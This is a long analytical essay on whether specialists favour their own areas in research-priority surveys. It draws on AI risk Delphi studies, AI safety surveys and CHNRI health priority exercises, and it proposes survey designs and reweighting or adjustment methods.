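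A related study, *Ocean research priorities* (Mason, Rudd and Crowder, 2017), compared scientists, policymakers and people in the fishing industry in the United States. Ocean acidification and three other topics were in the top ten for both scientists and the other groups. Beyond these, scientists favored questions about acidification and marine protected areas, while people in fishing wanted policymakers to use local ecological knowledge, much of which fishers hold. Greater use of that knowledge would give fishers more influence, but they may also be the ones who notice when official science has missed something.

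Rudd suggested that many social scientists want research that helps change how people treat the ocean, while most natural scientists want to supply information about it, and that these priorities need not conflict. He did not conclude that any discipline was biased. If he is right, the groups were partly answering different questions. When asked which topic is most important, an ecologist might think of what scientists least understand about the sea, while a social scientist might think of what most obstructs its protection. If this explains much of the gap between the groups, a survey that defines importance, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their threshold for severe harm, should find a smaller gap.

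## What surveys of AI experts show, and how to measure the effect

Rudd could compare specialists with everyone else because each marine scientist judged all 67 questions. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 272 AI experts let everyone judge the whole list of risks on only one question. The study covers risks from AI rather than research areas, but the two often correspond. For example, an expert on AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain probably works on something close to interpretability.

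### Who rated severity and who chose the top concerns

Each expert first marked the risks they had expertise in. For those risks only, they estimated how much harm AI would do by September 2030, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The number of people who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most.

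Overreliance and unsafe use, the risk that people come to depend on AI systems or trust them when they shouldn't, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The whole panel chose the top concerns, but only self-declared experts on overreliance rated its severity. The specialists seem less worried about their own subject than the rest of the panel.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more, or that experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture. But they mention the opposite possibility among the study's limitations, that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about the risks they know best.

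The severity scale could explain the mismatch by itself. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which don't fit any of the ten. An expert could be very worried that millions of lonely people will come to depend on chatbots and have no way to record that on the scale.

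Other risks showed the opposite pattern. Competitive dynamics, a race between developers or countries that tempts them to release unsafe systems, had one of the three highest severity ratings but wasn't among the panel's top five concerns. False information ranked fifth by severity and also missed the top five. On these two risks, the specialists look more worried than everybody else. But false information overlaps with two risks that did make the top five, large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality, so people who worried about misinformation in general had to divide their three choices among several versions of it.

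Even a perfect match between the two lists would not have ruled out an own-area effect. If the specialists on every risk had overstated its severity by half a point, the order would not have changed. Comparing the lists could at most show that some groups of specialists exaggerate more than others, and it can't show even that when the lists come from different questions as well as different people.

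The specialists were also part of the panel that chose the top concerns. The 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance made up 41% of that panel. On average, each panelist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. Few people can do research on eight subjects at once, so the severity ratings probably combine the views of people who work on a risk with those of people who only know about it.

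The later rounds also could not bring in outsiders' views on severity, because only a risk's declared experts rated it. One panelist, who gave AI discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, wrote, "I see this on my research in AI fairness and safety." Another specialist in discrimination would have trouble telling whether these estimates reflect firsthand knowledge or come from seeing discrimination every day at work and other risks only in the news.

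### A better comparison within the same study

The question about top concerns could be a fairer test, because everyone chose from the same list. For each risk, an analyst could compare the share of declared experts who chose it with the share of other panelists who did. A panelist's general tendency to give high or low ratings would hardly matter, since nobody could choose more than three risks.

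For overreliance, this would compare 111 experts with 161 others. If about a fifth of each group chose it, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, so only a large gap would be detectable. Combining all 24 risks would reduce the standard error to about one point. The analyst would also have to account for how many risks each person claimed expertise in. Someone who claimed expertise in eight of the 24 and chose three at random would pick one of her own on average, while someone who claimed 16 would pick two.

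None of the study's 14 supplementary files includes this comparison. Saeri and colleagues have made the data public, so another researcher could make the comparison if the files link each person's claimed expertise to their choices.

An older comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chances of disasters that could threaten humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's results, first published in 2023, as evidence that subject experts often assign significantly higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. This fits a positive own-area effect, but superforecasters differ from AI experts in how they make predictions as well as in what they work on. Comparing AI specialists with experts on other dangers, such as pandemics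 or nuclear war, would test the effect more directly. If each group rated its own danger as more likely than the other groups did, forecasting skill alone could not explain the gap.

### Surveys that record what people work on

Irregular, one of the organizations behind the 2026 agenda for AI security by Gekker and colleagues, says in its announcement, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, that the agenda drew on more than 20 experts from AI companies, government and universities. Shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices did best on cost-effectiveness. The projects that did best on importance tended to need government action, large partnerships or deep technical research.

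The announcement presents both lists as results for the group as a whole. Irregular's business is testing AI systems, so a funder might want to know whether experts who do such testing rated assessment protocols higher than the other experts did. But only 14 people took part in the workshop that rated the projects' importance, too few for a comparison between groups to show much.

A larger survey, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), did record its respondents' expertise. The 111 respondents were American national security practitioners, surveyed between April and July 2026. Some sections went only to people with the relevant expertise, but everyone ranked the same list of threats and divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology, such as biotechnology, robotics or quantum technology. Fixing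 the total, like Rudd's method, removes differences in how generously people score.

AI combined with software and cybersecurity received an average of 22 points. An even split would have given each of the six combinations about 17, and the other five all came within two points of that. Cybersecurity specialists, who made up about 16% of respondents, probably didn't produce the whole lead by favoring their own subject. If everyone else had given cybersecurity an even share, each specialist would have needed to give it about 50 points to raise the average to 22. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that most respondents instead spread their points across nearly all six combinations. Cybersecurity specialists could still have contributed to the lead, as could people who work on software among the 55% of respondents who listed technology or technology policy as their expertise.

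Comparing the specialists' average with everyone else's would show how much they contributed, but the main results combine all respondents. It would also be imprecise, because only about 18 respondents were cybersecurity specialists. If individual allocations had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 points.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) is the survey that comes closest to testing whether AI safety researchers favor their own specialties. The researchers surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 were primarily technical researchers, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on normative questions, such as which values AI should follow. Respondents rated the usefulness of research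 methods that involve human subjects, including interviews, surveys and experiments.

Technical researchers tended to value this research less than the others did, and they also collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to unfamiliarity with the methods and to different ideas of what counts as evidence. Travis and Collins saw a similar pattern on British grant committees, where members favored work that shared their outlook. It seems unlikely that technical researchers were just harsher in general, but ruling that out would require a comparison with their ratings of technical methods. The survey asked about both kinds of method in four scenarios.

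The respondents may also have been unusually interested in human research. They answered a survey about it without pay, and most of those interviewed had some experience with it or with something similar. If technical researchers who dislike such work ignored the invitation, the gap in the wider field could be larger.

A preference for certain methods could easily affect ratings of research areas, because some areas are defined by a method. For example, people who think the internal workings of a model are the best evidence about it already have a reason to rate interpretability highly, as do people who favor interviews when they rate studies of users. Other areas, such as evaluations for chemical and biological risks, are named after a problem, and people with different favorite methods could agree that the problem is important. An own-area effect might therefore be larger for some areas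 on a priority survey than for others, but a survey about methods can't show whether it is.

### A survey that would measure the gap

The 2025 survey had no identifiable outsiders to compare with its insiders. A small change would have provided them.

Before rating any areas, each respondent would choose their main area from the list. The survey software would then add five others at random and show all six in random order. People who worked in two areas could mark both. Respondents in the 2025 survey rated about ten areas each, so rating six would not be too much work.

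The software has to draw the five areas because people who choose for themselves tend to choose areas they know or like. Their ratings would then overstate how highly outsiders regard those areas. A "don't know" option brings some of this problem back, so the organizers should report how often outsiders used it for each area.

The survey team can leave out names and store only a random number for each respondent, the person's main area, and the six ratings. It should also leave out employers, because in a small field an area and an employer may be enough to identify someone. If an area has only one or two insiders, the team could keep their individual ratings private and publish the overall results.

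An analyst would then estimate the own-area effect, β, from the ratings:

rating = merit of the area + rater severity + β × own + noise

Here "own" is 1 for insiders and 0 for outsiders. A survey of two people shows how it works.

| Respondent | Rating of interpretability | Rating of hardware security |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 5 | 4 |
| Hardware security specialist | 3 | 3 |

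The interpretability insider rated interpretability two points higher than the outsider did, which taken alone suggests strong favoritism. The hardware security insider rated hardware security one point lower than the outsider did, which taken alone suggests harshness toward their own field. Both impressions come partly from the interpretability insider being a more generous rater.

To remove differences in generosity, the analyst compares ratings within each person. The interpretability researcher rated her own area one point higher than the other area, and the hardware specialist rated both the same. Averaging these differences of 1 and 0 gives an own-area effect of 0.5 points. Averaging also cancels any difference in merit, because each area is one person's own and the other person's outside area. If the ratings contain no noise, the researcher is 1.5 points more generous than the specialist,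 and interpretability has half a point more merit than the other area.

Two people's ratings contain far too much noise for this to mean anything. With n respondents who each rate their own area and k others, and noise with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of β is roughly:

standard error = σ × √((1 + 1/k) ÷ n)

The 1 comes from the single rating of a respondent's own area, and the 1/k comes from the average of the outside ratings. With 50 respondents, five outside ratings each and noise of one point, the standard error is about 0.15 points. The table lists the standard error for other combinations.

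| Respondents | One outside rating each | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Once each person has rated a few areas outside their own, asking them to rate more of these areas helps little, because each person still gives only one rating of their own area. Recruiting more people helps much more.

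The 2025 survey's 53 respondents would have been enough to detect a large effect. The gaps between medical specialties corresponded to about 0.3 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. With a standard error of 0.15, a survey of that size would very probably detect an effect of 0.6 points but would have only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.3. It would need about 105 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

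The formula leaves out uncertainty about the areas' merit. This doesn't matter when every area has the same number of insiders and of outside ratings, because merit then cancels out, as it did for the two people above. Real surveys are less balanced. If half of 50 respondents worked in one of ten areas and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine, the standard error would rise to about 0.18. If the 50 respondents were spread thinly over 105 areas, it would be about 0.2.

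The formula also assumes the effect is the same for everybody. If it varied between people with a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error for 50 respondents would be about 0.17 instead of 0.15. And β is an average over all the areas. For one area with five insiders, the standard error would be about half a point, so a funder couldn't use a survey of this size to find out which specialists were the most enthusiastic about their own work.

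### Complications in the ratings

A rating scale's upper limit can hide an own-area effect. If outsiders give an area an average of 4.6 out of 5, the insiders' average can be at most 0.4 points higher. This leaves the least room for a gap in the highest-ranked areas, which funders care about most. A scale from 0 to 100 would help, particularly if respondents were told to reserve the highest scores for one or two areas.

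Outsiders may also give a safe 3 to anything they don't understand. Insiders would then look biased toward good areas and harsh toward bad ones, only because the outsiders were uninformed. Asking respondents how well they know each area would help identify such answers. An analyst could then compare insiders with outsiders who know the area well but don't work in it, such as people who test AI models using interpretability tools that others have built.

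If the gap disappeared in this comparison, familiarity or knowledge would be a better explanation than a career interest. If it remained, the explanation could be a career interest, a belief that led the insiders into the area, or knowledge that comes only from doing the work. People judge their own familiarity by different standards, so their judgments would be less reliable than a record of what each person works on.

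Low response rates could also bias the result. About one in ten people invited to the 2025 survey responded, as did about one in five of those whose invitations the Delphi team could track. If insiders who love their area are more likely to reply than insiders who have grown tired of it, the survey will overstate the effect in the field. To check for this, the survey team could send a short version with two or three ratings to a random sample of the people who ignored the first invitation, and compare their answers with those of the people who replied to it.

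### Separating choice, knowledge and bias

Even if a gap is measured well, a single round of ratings can't show whether it comes from bias, better information or people's choice of area, but other kinds of data could.

Surveying the same people every year can help show whether experts already rated an area highly before they moved into it. If an expert rated interpretability 4.5 while she worked on hardware security and still rated it 4.5 two years after moving to interpretability, her work there didn't raise her rating. If her rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5, she may have learned something or become attached to her new work. The researchers would also need to know how ratings of interpretability changed among people who didn't move, since a breakthrough could have raised everyone's ratings.

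Comparing people's ratings before and after they change areas could take years. If 300 people answered every year and a tenth of them changed areas, there would be 30 moves a year. If each rating has one point of noise, the average change in 30 people's ratings has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so one year's moves would reveal only a large shift. Asking people to recall what they thought before they moved would be quicker but much less reliable, since someone who now believes in an area may forget how skeptical she once was.

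If career interest leads people to rate their own area highly, their ratings should fall soon after they leave it, whereas ratings based on what they learned there should persist. But many people leave because they have lost faith in their work, which would also lower their ratings. People who left because their employer closed the team or their grant ended would be more informative.

Assigning researchers to areas by lottery would rule out the explanation that they chose areas they already favored. A training program could ask each new researcher to name three areas they would be happy to work in, then pick one by lottery. Researchers would rate all three areas before the lottery and again a year later. Before the lottery, the assigned area should rate no higher on average than the other two. If it rated higher a year later, working in the area must have caused the difference. With 100 researchers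 and one point of noise in each rating, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.12 points.

A lottery would resemble the medical school experiment, but it would randomly assign people to fields instead of proposals to evaluators. It would still not show whether people who rated their assigned field higher were biased or better informed. A year may also be too short to form the attachment that comes from building a career, and people who agree to a lottery may care less about their area than most researchers do.

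Separating bias from knowledge requires checking the ratings against results. This is easiest for tractability, which the 2025 survey already tied to measurable progress within two years. Organizers could turn the survey question into a forecast by setting a measure of progress and a target for each area before anyone gives a rating. For interpretability, the measure might be the share of deliberately planted faults that researchers can find in a model by examining its internal workings. After two years, judges who don't know the original ratings would decide whether each funded area had met its target.

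Li's method could then separate the two explanations. Knowledge would make insiders' forecasts better at telling successful areas from unsuccessful ones, while bias would raise their forecasts at every level of success. But a funder would see results only for the areas that received money, and a few dozen areas would give far less evidence than Li's 93,558 applications.

Importance is much harder to check, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves no record of which research prevented it. The Delphi study's severity estimates can be partly checked, because they have a deadline and thresholds measured in units such as deaths and dollars. Its panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the other six more than 5%. Added together, these estimates imply that on average at least two of the risks would cause a catastrophe. But the risks are connected,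 so several catastrophes could happen together or none could happen, and neither outcome would show much about the panel's accuracy.

The less extreme estimates, such as the financial losses from fraud or cyberattacks, will be easier to score. But an analyst could learn only whether the specialists were too worried, because no outsiders gave severity estimates to compare with theirs. To make that comparison in a future survey, organizers need to collect outsiders' estimates before the outcomes are known.

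## How the mix of respondents changes the ranking, and how to balance it

An own-area effect of half a point doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If specialists in every area rate their own area half a point higher, their preferences might cancel in the average, and a funder could ignore them. Organizers of large priority exercises often count on this cancellation.

The best-documented exercises use the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Rudan (2025), who helped create the method, reports in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that it became the most widely used way to set health research priorities within ten years. Experts propose research ideas, which the organizers merge into one list. The experts then judge every idea on several criteria, such as feasibility and whether the research would help the most vulnerable people. They answer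 yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or leave a blank if they don't know enough. An idea's final score is its average over the criteria, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Yoshida, Cousens and colleagues (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, concede that researchers may give high scores to the areas they prefer. Their remedy is a group large enough that no individual has much effect on the result. This reduces the effect of one person's eccentric opinions, but not of a preference that 40 of 100 respondents share, because a group twice as large will contain about 80 such people.

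### When preferences cancel

Suppose everyone rates every area. Rater severity then adds the same amount to every area's average, and with enough respondents the noise nearly disappears. Leaving out the constant for severity, the rating model becomes:

mean rating = merit + insider share × own-area effect

The insider share is the fraction of an area's raters who work in it. Multiplying this share by the own-area effect gives the amount that insiders' favoritism adds to the area's average rating. The averages wrongly rank a weaker area above a stronger one when this amount is larger for the weaker area by more than the difference in merit.

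In a hypothetical survey, 100 respondents all rate areas A and B. Area A has a merit of 4.0 and area B a merit of 4.1, so B should come first. Of the respondents, 40 work in A, 5 in B, and 55 elsewhere. The table shows the average ratings from this group and from others.

| Who rates the areas | Own-area effect (A, B) | Mean of A | Mean of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | none | 4.00 | 4.10 | B |
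| 40% insiders for A, 5% for B | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.20 | 4.125 | A |
| 10% insiders for each | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.05 | 4.15 | B |
| Insiders only | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.60 | B |
| Insiders only | 0.7, 0.5 | 4.70 | 4.60 | A |

In the second row, specialists in A and B are equally partial, but there are more specialists in A, so A gains 0.2 points while B gains 0.025. The difference of 0.175 points is larger than B's lead in merit, so A ranks first. With an effect of 0.5 points, A would rank first whenever its insider share exceeded B's by more than 20 percentage points.

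In a real survey of 100 people, chance could also swap the ranks of these two areas. If each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14. A larger survey would reduce that error but not the 0.175 points.

The last two rows resemble the 2025 AI safety survey, whose respondents rated only areas within their expertise. That restriction makes the insider shares more equal across areas, since nearly everyone who rates an area is some kind of insider. But it can't equalize the insider effects, which are probably larger in controversial areas than in settled ones.

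Experts' preferences for their own specialties nearly cancel when a survey covers many areas and its respondents are spread evenly over them. Suppose each of 105 areas had about 1% of the respondents, everyone rated every area, and specialists rated their own area half a point higher than they otherwise would. Each area's average would rise by only 0.005. Even if some specialists favored their own area three times as much as others did, the ranking would hardly change. An organizer can check whether respondents are spread evenly enough by counting how many work in each area.

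The formula measures only how far the ranking departs from the one outsiders would give, which may not be the right one.

### When each area has its own raters

The formula becomes less friendly when different people rate different areas:

mean rating = merit + average severity of the area's raters + insider share × own-area effect

Suppose the strictness of respondents' ratings varies with a standard deviation of half a point. If three people rate area A and three others rate area B, differences in strictness alone give the gap between the two average ratings a standard error of 0.41 points. This error shrinks as more people rate each area, but only if strict and generous raters are spread randomly across the areas.

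Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in another paper in the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, analyzed an exercise on newborn health in which 91 people scored 205 ideas. Scorers in low- and middle-income countries gave a median total score of 72 out of 100, and those in high-income countries gave 57. Across the criteria, the difference ranged from 7 points on whether research could answer the question to 24 points on whether it would help the most vulnerable. If only scorers in poorer countries felt able to judge an idea, it would start with an advantage of about 15 points, or 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

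Correcting for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings can penalize good research areas if people rate only the best ones. Healy (2012), in *Ratings and Field Position*, examined philosophers' ratings of one another's departments and found that the median rater in Australia and New Zealand gave an average score of 3.62, compared with 2.98 for the median rater in the United States. But the Australians and New Zealanders also rated far fewer departments, 47 compared with 81, and Healy suspected that they had mostly rated the famous ones. If so, subtracting their averages would have unfairly lowered the scores of the good departments they rated. The same would happen if an AI safety researcher rated only three areas, all of them excellent.

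The CHNRI guidelines avoid this problem by asking each scorer to judge all the ideas on a given criterion, but this reduces the number of replies. Yoshida and colleagues report that in the first 50 exercises about 60% of the people invited proposed ideas, but only about 35% went on to score the full list, which can take several hours. The problem also returns when scorers leave answers blank. In an exercise on cholera, *Application of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) methodology*, the organizers excluded "don't know" answers from the scores, so the raters could differ from one question to the next. They did shuffle the order of the subject blocks for each person, so that people who gave up halfway wouldn't all have scored the same subject. Giving each respondent a few areas at random, as in the survey design proposed earlier, would require less of each person and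 still spread the strict raters across areas.

### Rankings from different groups of scorers

The medical panels showed that a panel's make-up can change its ratings, but there is less evidence on whether it changes a ranking of research priorities. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, says that researchers have seldom investigated how a panel's make-up affects Delphi results.

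The newborn health exercise provides the most detailed test. Yoshida and colleagues recalculated the ranking for separate groups of scorers. Those in high-income countries and those in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas, and researchers and non-researchers shared 10.

Some of this disagreement is chance, because any two groups of people will differ. To estimate how much, the team drew thousands of random samples from the 91 scorers and compared each sample's top 20 with the full group's. Samples of 15 people typically shared 12 ideas with the full group, and samples of 55 shared 15. Two separate groups should overlap slightly less than these figures suggest, because both groups' averages contain chance errors. The panel had 53 people from richer countries and 38 from poorer ones. Two random groups of those sizes should differ from each other about as much as a random sample of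 22 differs from the full panel, which suggests an overlap of about 12 or 13. An overlap of 10 might be due to chance, but 8 is hard to explain that way. Yoshida and colleagues also concluded that the country groups differed more than the occupational ones.

The combined list was closer to the opinions of scorers in high-income countries, who made up 58% of the panel. Of the combined top 20 ideas, 17 were also in that group's top 20, while 11 were in the top 20 of scorers in poorer countries. The idea that ranked third in high-income countries came sixth overall, although it wasn't in the other group's top 20. The idea that ranked fourth in poorer countries didn't make the combined top 20. A panel with the opposite balance could well have published a different list.

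This result shows that the mix of respondents matters, but it doesn't show that scorers favor their own areas, because a scorer's country isn't an area of research. A comparison of occupations comes closer to showing that. Drawing on earlier exercises, Yoshida and colleagues report that health program managers favored research on putting treatments into practice, and that researchers favored research on new technology. Both groups seem to have preferred research close to their own work.

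Yet each group was more doubtful than the other about the part of the process it knew. Researchers were less optimistic than program managers about whether a study could answer its question, but more optimistic about whether the resulting treatment would be deliverable and affordable. This fits the view that insiders see more obstacles. The interpretability researcher showed a similar pattern when she marked down a proposal in her field but still rated the field highly.

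Rudan writes that reviewers of papers that use the CHNRI method often object that a different group of experts would have ranked the ideas differently. He answers that once 45 to 55 knowledgeable people have scored the ideas, adding more can't produce a statistically significantly different result. But the evidence for this comes from random samples of one group of 91 scorers. Each sample has roughly the same mix of countries and occupations as the full group, so the samples show only how stable the ranking is when the mix stays the same.

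*Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, an exercise with 42 scorers, provides better evidence for his view. It looked for clusters of people with similar scores and found none, so the panel is unlikely to have split into camps. The search could still have missed a modest own-area effect, because such an effect changes only a few of each person's scores.

Philosophers in different specialties also ranked departments similarly. In *rating and specialties* (2012), Healy tested whether having many ethicists and philosophers of mind among the raters would tilt the department rankings because people favored their own specialties. He recalculated the ranking using only the votes of each specialty, and later using only the votes of raters from departments of similar standing. The order was very similar each time. The top eight or nine departments hardly moved, and most of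 the disagreement was in the middle and lower middle of the table. Raters at the lowest-ranked fifth of departments consistently gave higher scores than those at the highest-ranked fifth, but they did so for almost every department.

This test is weaker than it looks because each department usually covers several specialties. Most employ both ethicists and philosophers of mind, so an ethicist who overrates ethics will raise many departments at once. In an AI safety survey, the items being ranked are the specialties themselves, so a respondent who favors one raises only that item and perhaps closely related ones.

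Organizers sometimes try to widen a panel's perspective by letting other people weight the criteria, without changing the experts' scores. In South Africa, 30 people, including clinicians, officials and a member of the public, gave equity 30% more weight than usual and feasibility 19% less (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016, a third paper in the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*). The order changed somewhat, but the top 20 ideas stayed the same. In a similar exercise in India, the top 15 stayed the same.

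An idea that scored 80 on equity and 60 on the other four criteria would have averaged 64 before the change and only about 65 after it. According to Rudan, six national experts had scored the 63 South African ideas, and every weighting used their scores. Consulting 30 more people about the criteria couldn't correct for anything those six had overrated.

### Quotas, weights and statistical adjustment

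The simplest correction is to recruit a balanced group from the start. The newborn health exercise sent 200 invitations to researchers, reserving 50 for people in low- and middle-income countries and another 50 for specialists in stillbirth, a small group the organizers didn't want the others to swamp. They also invited about 400 program managers. As replies came in, they tracked who had answered and sent extra reminders to groups that were falling behind. *Research priorities in the same-day and urgent care workforce* checked its mix of respondents every week for the same reason.

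The people who reply may be a less balanced group than the people invited. Program managers received about two-thirds of the newborn health invitations, but only 30 of the 91 scorers described themselves as something other than a researcher. For a breast reconstruction survey reported in *Exploring methods the for selection and integration of stakeholder views*, Potter, Brookes and colleagues (2016) wanted 30 breast surgeons, 30 plastic surgeons, 30 specialist nurses and 10 psychologists. They got 40, 21, 20 and 7, and stopped only when they had run out of plastic surgeons, nurses and psychologists to ask.

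A quota also has to balance insiders and outsiders within each category. The late invitations in the 2025 AI safety survey went to experts in thinly covered categories. This could bring those categories more ratings from insiders, but not the missing ratings from outsiders.

Reweighting corrects the mix after the replies are in. Each person's weight is their area's target share divided by its actual share. In the example with 100 respondents, suppose the list has ten areas and the organizers want each to get a tenth of the total weight. The 40 people in A get a weight of 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, and the 5 people in B get 10 ÷ 5 = 2. The remaining 55, if they are spread about evenly over the other eight areas, get 80 ÷ 55, or about 1.45. The averages become 4.05 for A and 4.15 for B. Each person should keep the same weight for every area they rate. Otherwise, a generous rater could count for more in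 A's average than in B's, and differences in severity would no longer cancel.

Unequal weights make the averages less precise, because the result then depends more heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

If four people have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the weights sum to 6 and their squares sum to 12, so the effective sample size is 6² ÷ 12 = 3. Their weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average of three people's answers. The 100 respondents with weights of 0.25, 2 and 1.45 have an effective sample size of 72. If only one of them worked in B and 59 worked elsewhere, that one person would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would drop to about 47.

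Reweighting is therefore worthwhile only if the distortion it removes is larger than the noise it adds. In the example, with one point of noise per rating, reweighting breaks even at an own-area effect of about 0.25 points. If the real effect is smaller, the unweighted comparison of A and B will be closer to the truth on average, despite its bias. The gaps between medical specialties would be large enough to justify reweighting, though the smallest would only barely do so.

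Reweighting can't make up for missing opinions. If none of an area's insiders responded, reweighting can't add their views, and if only insiders rated each area, there are no outsider ratings to give more weight.

The other correction is to estimate the own-area effect and subtract it. If the estimate is 0.5 points, A's average falls by 0.40 × 0.5, to 4.00, and B's by 0.05 × 0.5, to 4.10. B regains first place if the estimate is above about 0.21 points. When different people rate different areas, a statistical model can estimate each area's merit, each rater's severity and the own-area effect together, if enough people have rated some of the same areas.

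Subtracting the effect also reduces precision. If the survey covered only A and B, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, and the adjusted comparison would be about as precise as an unadjusted one from 73 respondents. Reweighting loses almost exactly as much precision. Subtraction loses less when ratings of other areas help to estimate the effect, so it has an advantage in a long survey.

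Subtraction assumes that the effect is the same in every area. Suppose specialists in A add 0.7 points to their own area's score and specialists in B add 0.5, but the analyst subtracts 0.5 for both. If 40% of A's raters are insiders, its average stays 0.08 points too high. Reweighting both areas to 10% insiders would leave A with an advantage of only 0.02, and nobody would have to estimate the effect. Subtraction also discards whatever the insiders knew, because it pulls each average back to the outsiders' opinion, while reweighting gives the insiders' ratings a 10% weight.

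Exercises that bring patients and clinicians together often use a cruder form of reweighting, counting each group equally whatever its size. In *Research priorities for faecal incontinence in adults*, the organizers ranked the questions separately for professionals and for people with experience of the condition, then combined the two sets of ranks. This stops the larger group from dominating the result, but it ignores the vote margins, so a question that beat the next one by fifty votes gains no more than one that beat it by a single vote.

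*Research priorities for oral health in people with severe mental ill-health* describes adding up the points each question received within each of three groups, then averaging the three totals to give the groups equal weight. This works only if each total is first divided by the number of people in the group. Otherwise the average is the grand total divided by three, and the largest group has as much influence as before.

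Weighting groups equally can change which items rank highest. In *Identifying and prioritising unanswered research questions for people with hyperacusis* (a condition that makes everyday sounds seem unbearably loud), people with personal experience of the condition made up 67% of the 327 respondents. After equal weighting, 7 of their top 25 questions were not in the overall top 27.

Potter and colleagues compared the approaches on one set of answers, in which 215 patients and 88 professionals rated 34 outcomes that trials of breast reconstruction could measure. Treating everyone as one group gave a top ten. Combining the separate top tens of patients and professionals gave 12 outcomes, and combining those of every subgroup gave 18. Some of that growth is inevitable, because adding more groups' favorites can only lengthen the list, and a subgroup of seven psychologists will have a few odd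 favorites by chance.

More surprisingly, the combined top ten was the same as the professionals', although patients outnumbered professionals by more than two to one. Nine of the ten were also among the patients' favorites, so a small difference could have decided the last place. Still, the result shows why comparing group sizes isn't enough. A small group with strong preferences can move an average further than a large group with mild ones, and a small share of insiders can likewise matter if the own-area effect is large.

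### What mix to aim for

All these corrections except subtraction need a target mix of respondents, and the choice of target can decide the ranking. In *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19*, the 52 scorers came from an international society for global health, but the organizers argued that the scorers needed to resemble the world's global health researchers rather than the society's members. For AI safety, a survey team could aim for equal shares for every area, or for shares proportional to the number of researchers or amount of funding in each area.

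Equal shares follow most directly from the formula. If the own-area effect is about the same everywhere, giving every area the same insider share adds the same amount to every average. But small areas reduce the effective sample size. If only two people in the world work on an area, they get its whole share of the weight.

Surveying each area in proportion to its number of researchers is easier and sounds more democratic. The CHNRI exercise on childhood pneumonia came close to this by inviting the 200 most productive authors in the field, so topics with many active authors got many invitations. But this method favors popular areas, because their many insiders raise their average score. The higher score attracts funding, which pays for more insiders, who then answer the next survey.

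If having more respondents in an area raises its rating, a funder can't tell how much of a high score reflects what respondents think of the area and how much reflects how many of them work there. Areas may become popular for good reasons, so the larger ones may deserve their advantage, but a funder can look up how many people work in each area without running a survey.

Weighting by funding share has the same problem, but worse, because the shares reflect earlier decisions by the funders who want advice. An area that nobody has funded would get no weight, though finding such areas may be why the funder commissioned the survey. Funding shares are therefore a poor guide to what the field should become. They could still be useful for describing the field as it is, because they measure effort better than a headcount does where many people work on an area only part of the time.

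All of these targets depend on how the list divides the field. In the 2025 survey, the category on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling had seven areas, and the one on the general theory of deep learning had four. With equal shares for each of the 105 areas, specialists in the first category would get 6.7% of the weight and specialists in the second 3.8%. With equal shares for each of the 20 categories, both groups would get 5%. Whoever drew up the list would have determined this difference, probably without considering how votes would be weighted.

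Targets based on researchers or funding also have this problem. Suppose the organizers split area A into five parts, each with 8 of its 40 specialists and a merit of 4.0. If specialists add half a point only to their own part, each part gains 0.04 points, for a score of 4.04, and A loses first place to B at 4.125. If they add half a point to every part of A, each part gains 0.2 points, for a score of 4.2, and A's parts take the first five places.

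Even with an agreed division, someone must still choose the insider share that all areas will have in common. If the effects are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, B ranks first if insiders make up less than half of each area's raters, and A ranks first if they make up more than half. Choosing the share therefore means deciding how far to trust insiders. Rudan would want a high share. He describes experiments in which about 200 people answered factual questions with numerical answers. Their average answers were close to the truth in their own field, less accurate on general knowledge, and entirely inaccurate on another specialist field. He concluded that including people from outside a field makes a group's predictions worse. But specialists could have learned the answers to those questions, whereas nobody knows which area of AI safety will prevent the most harm.

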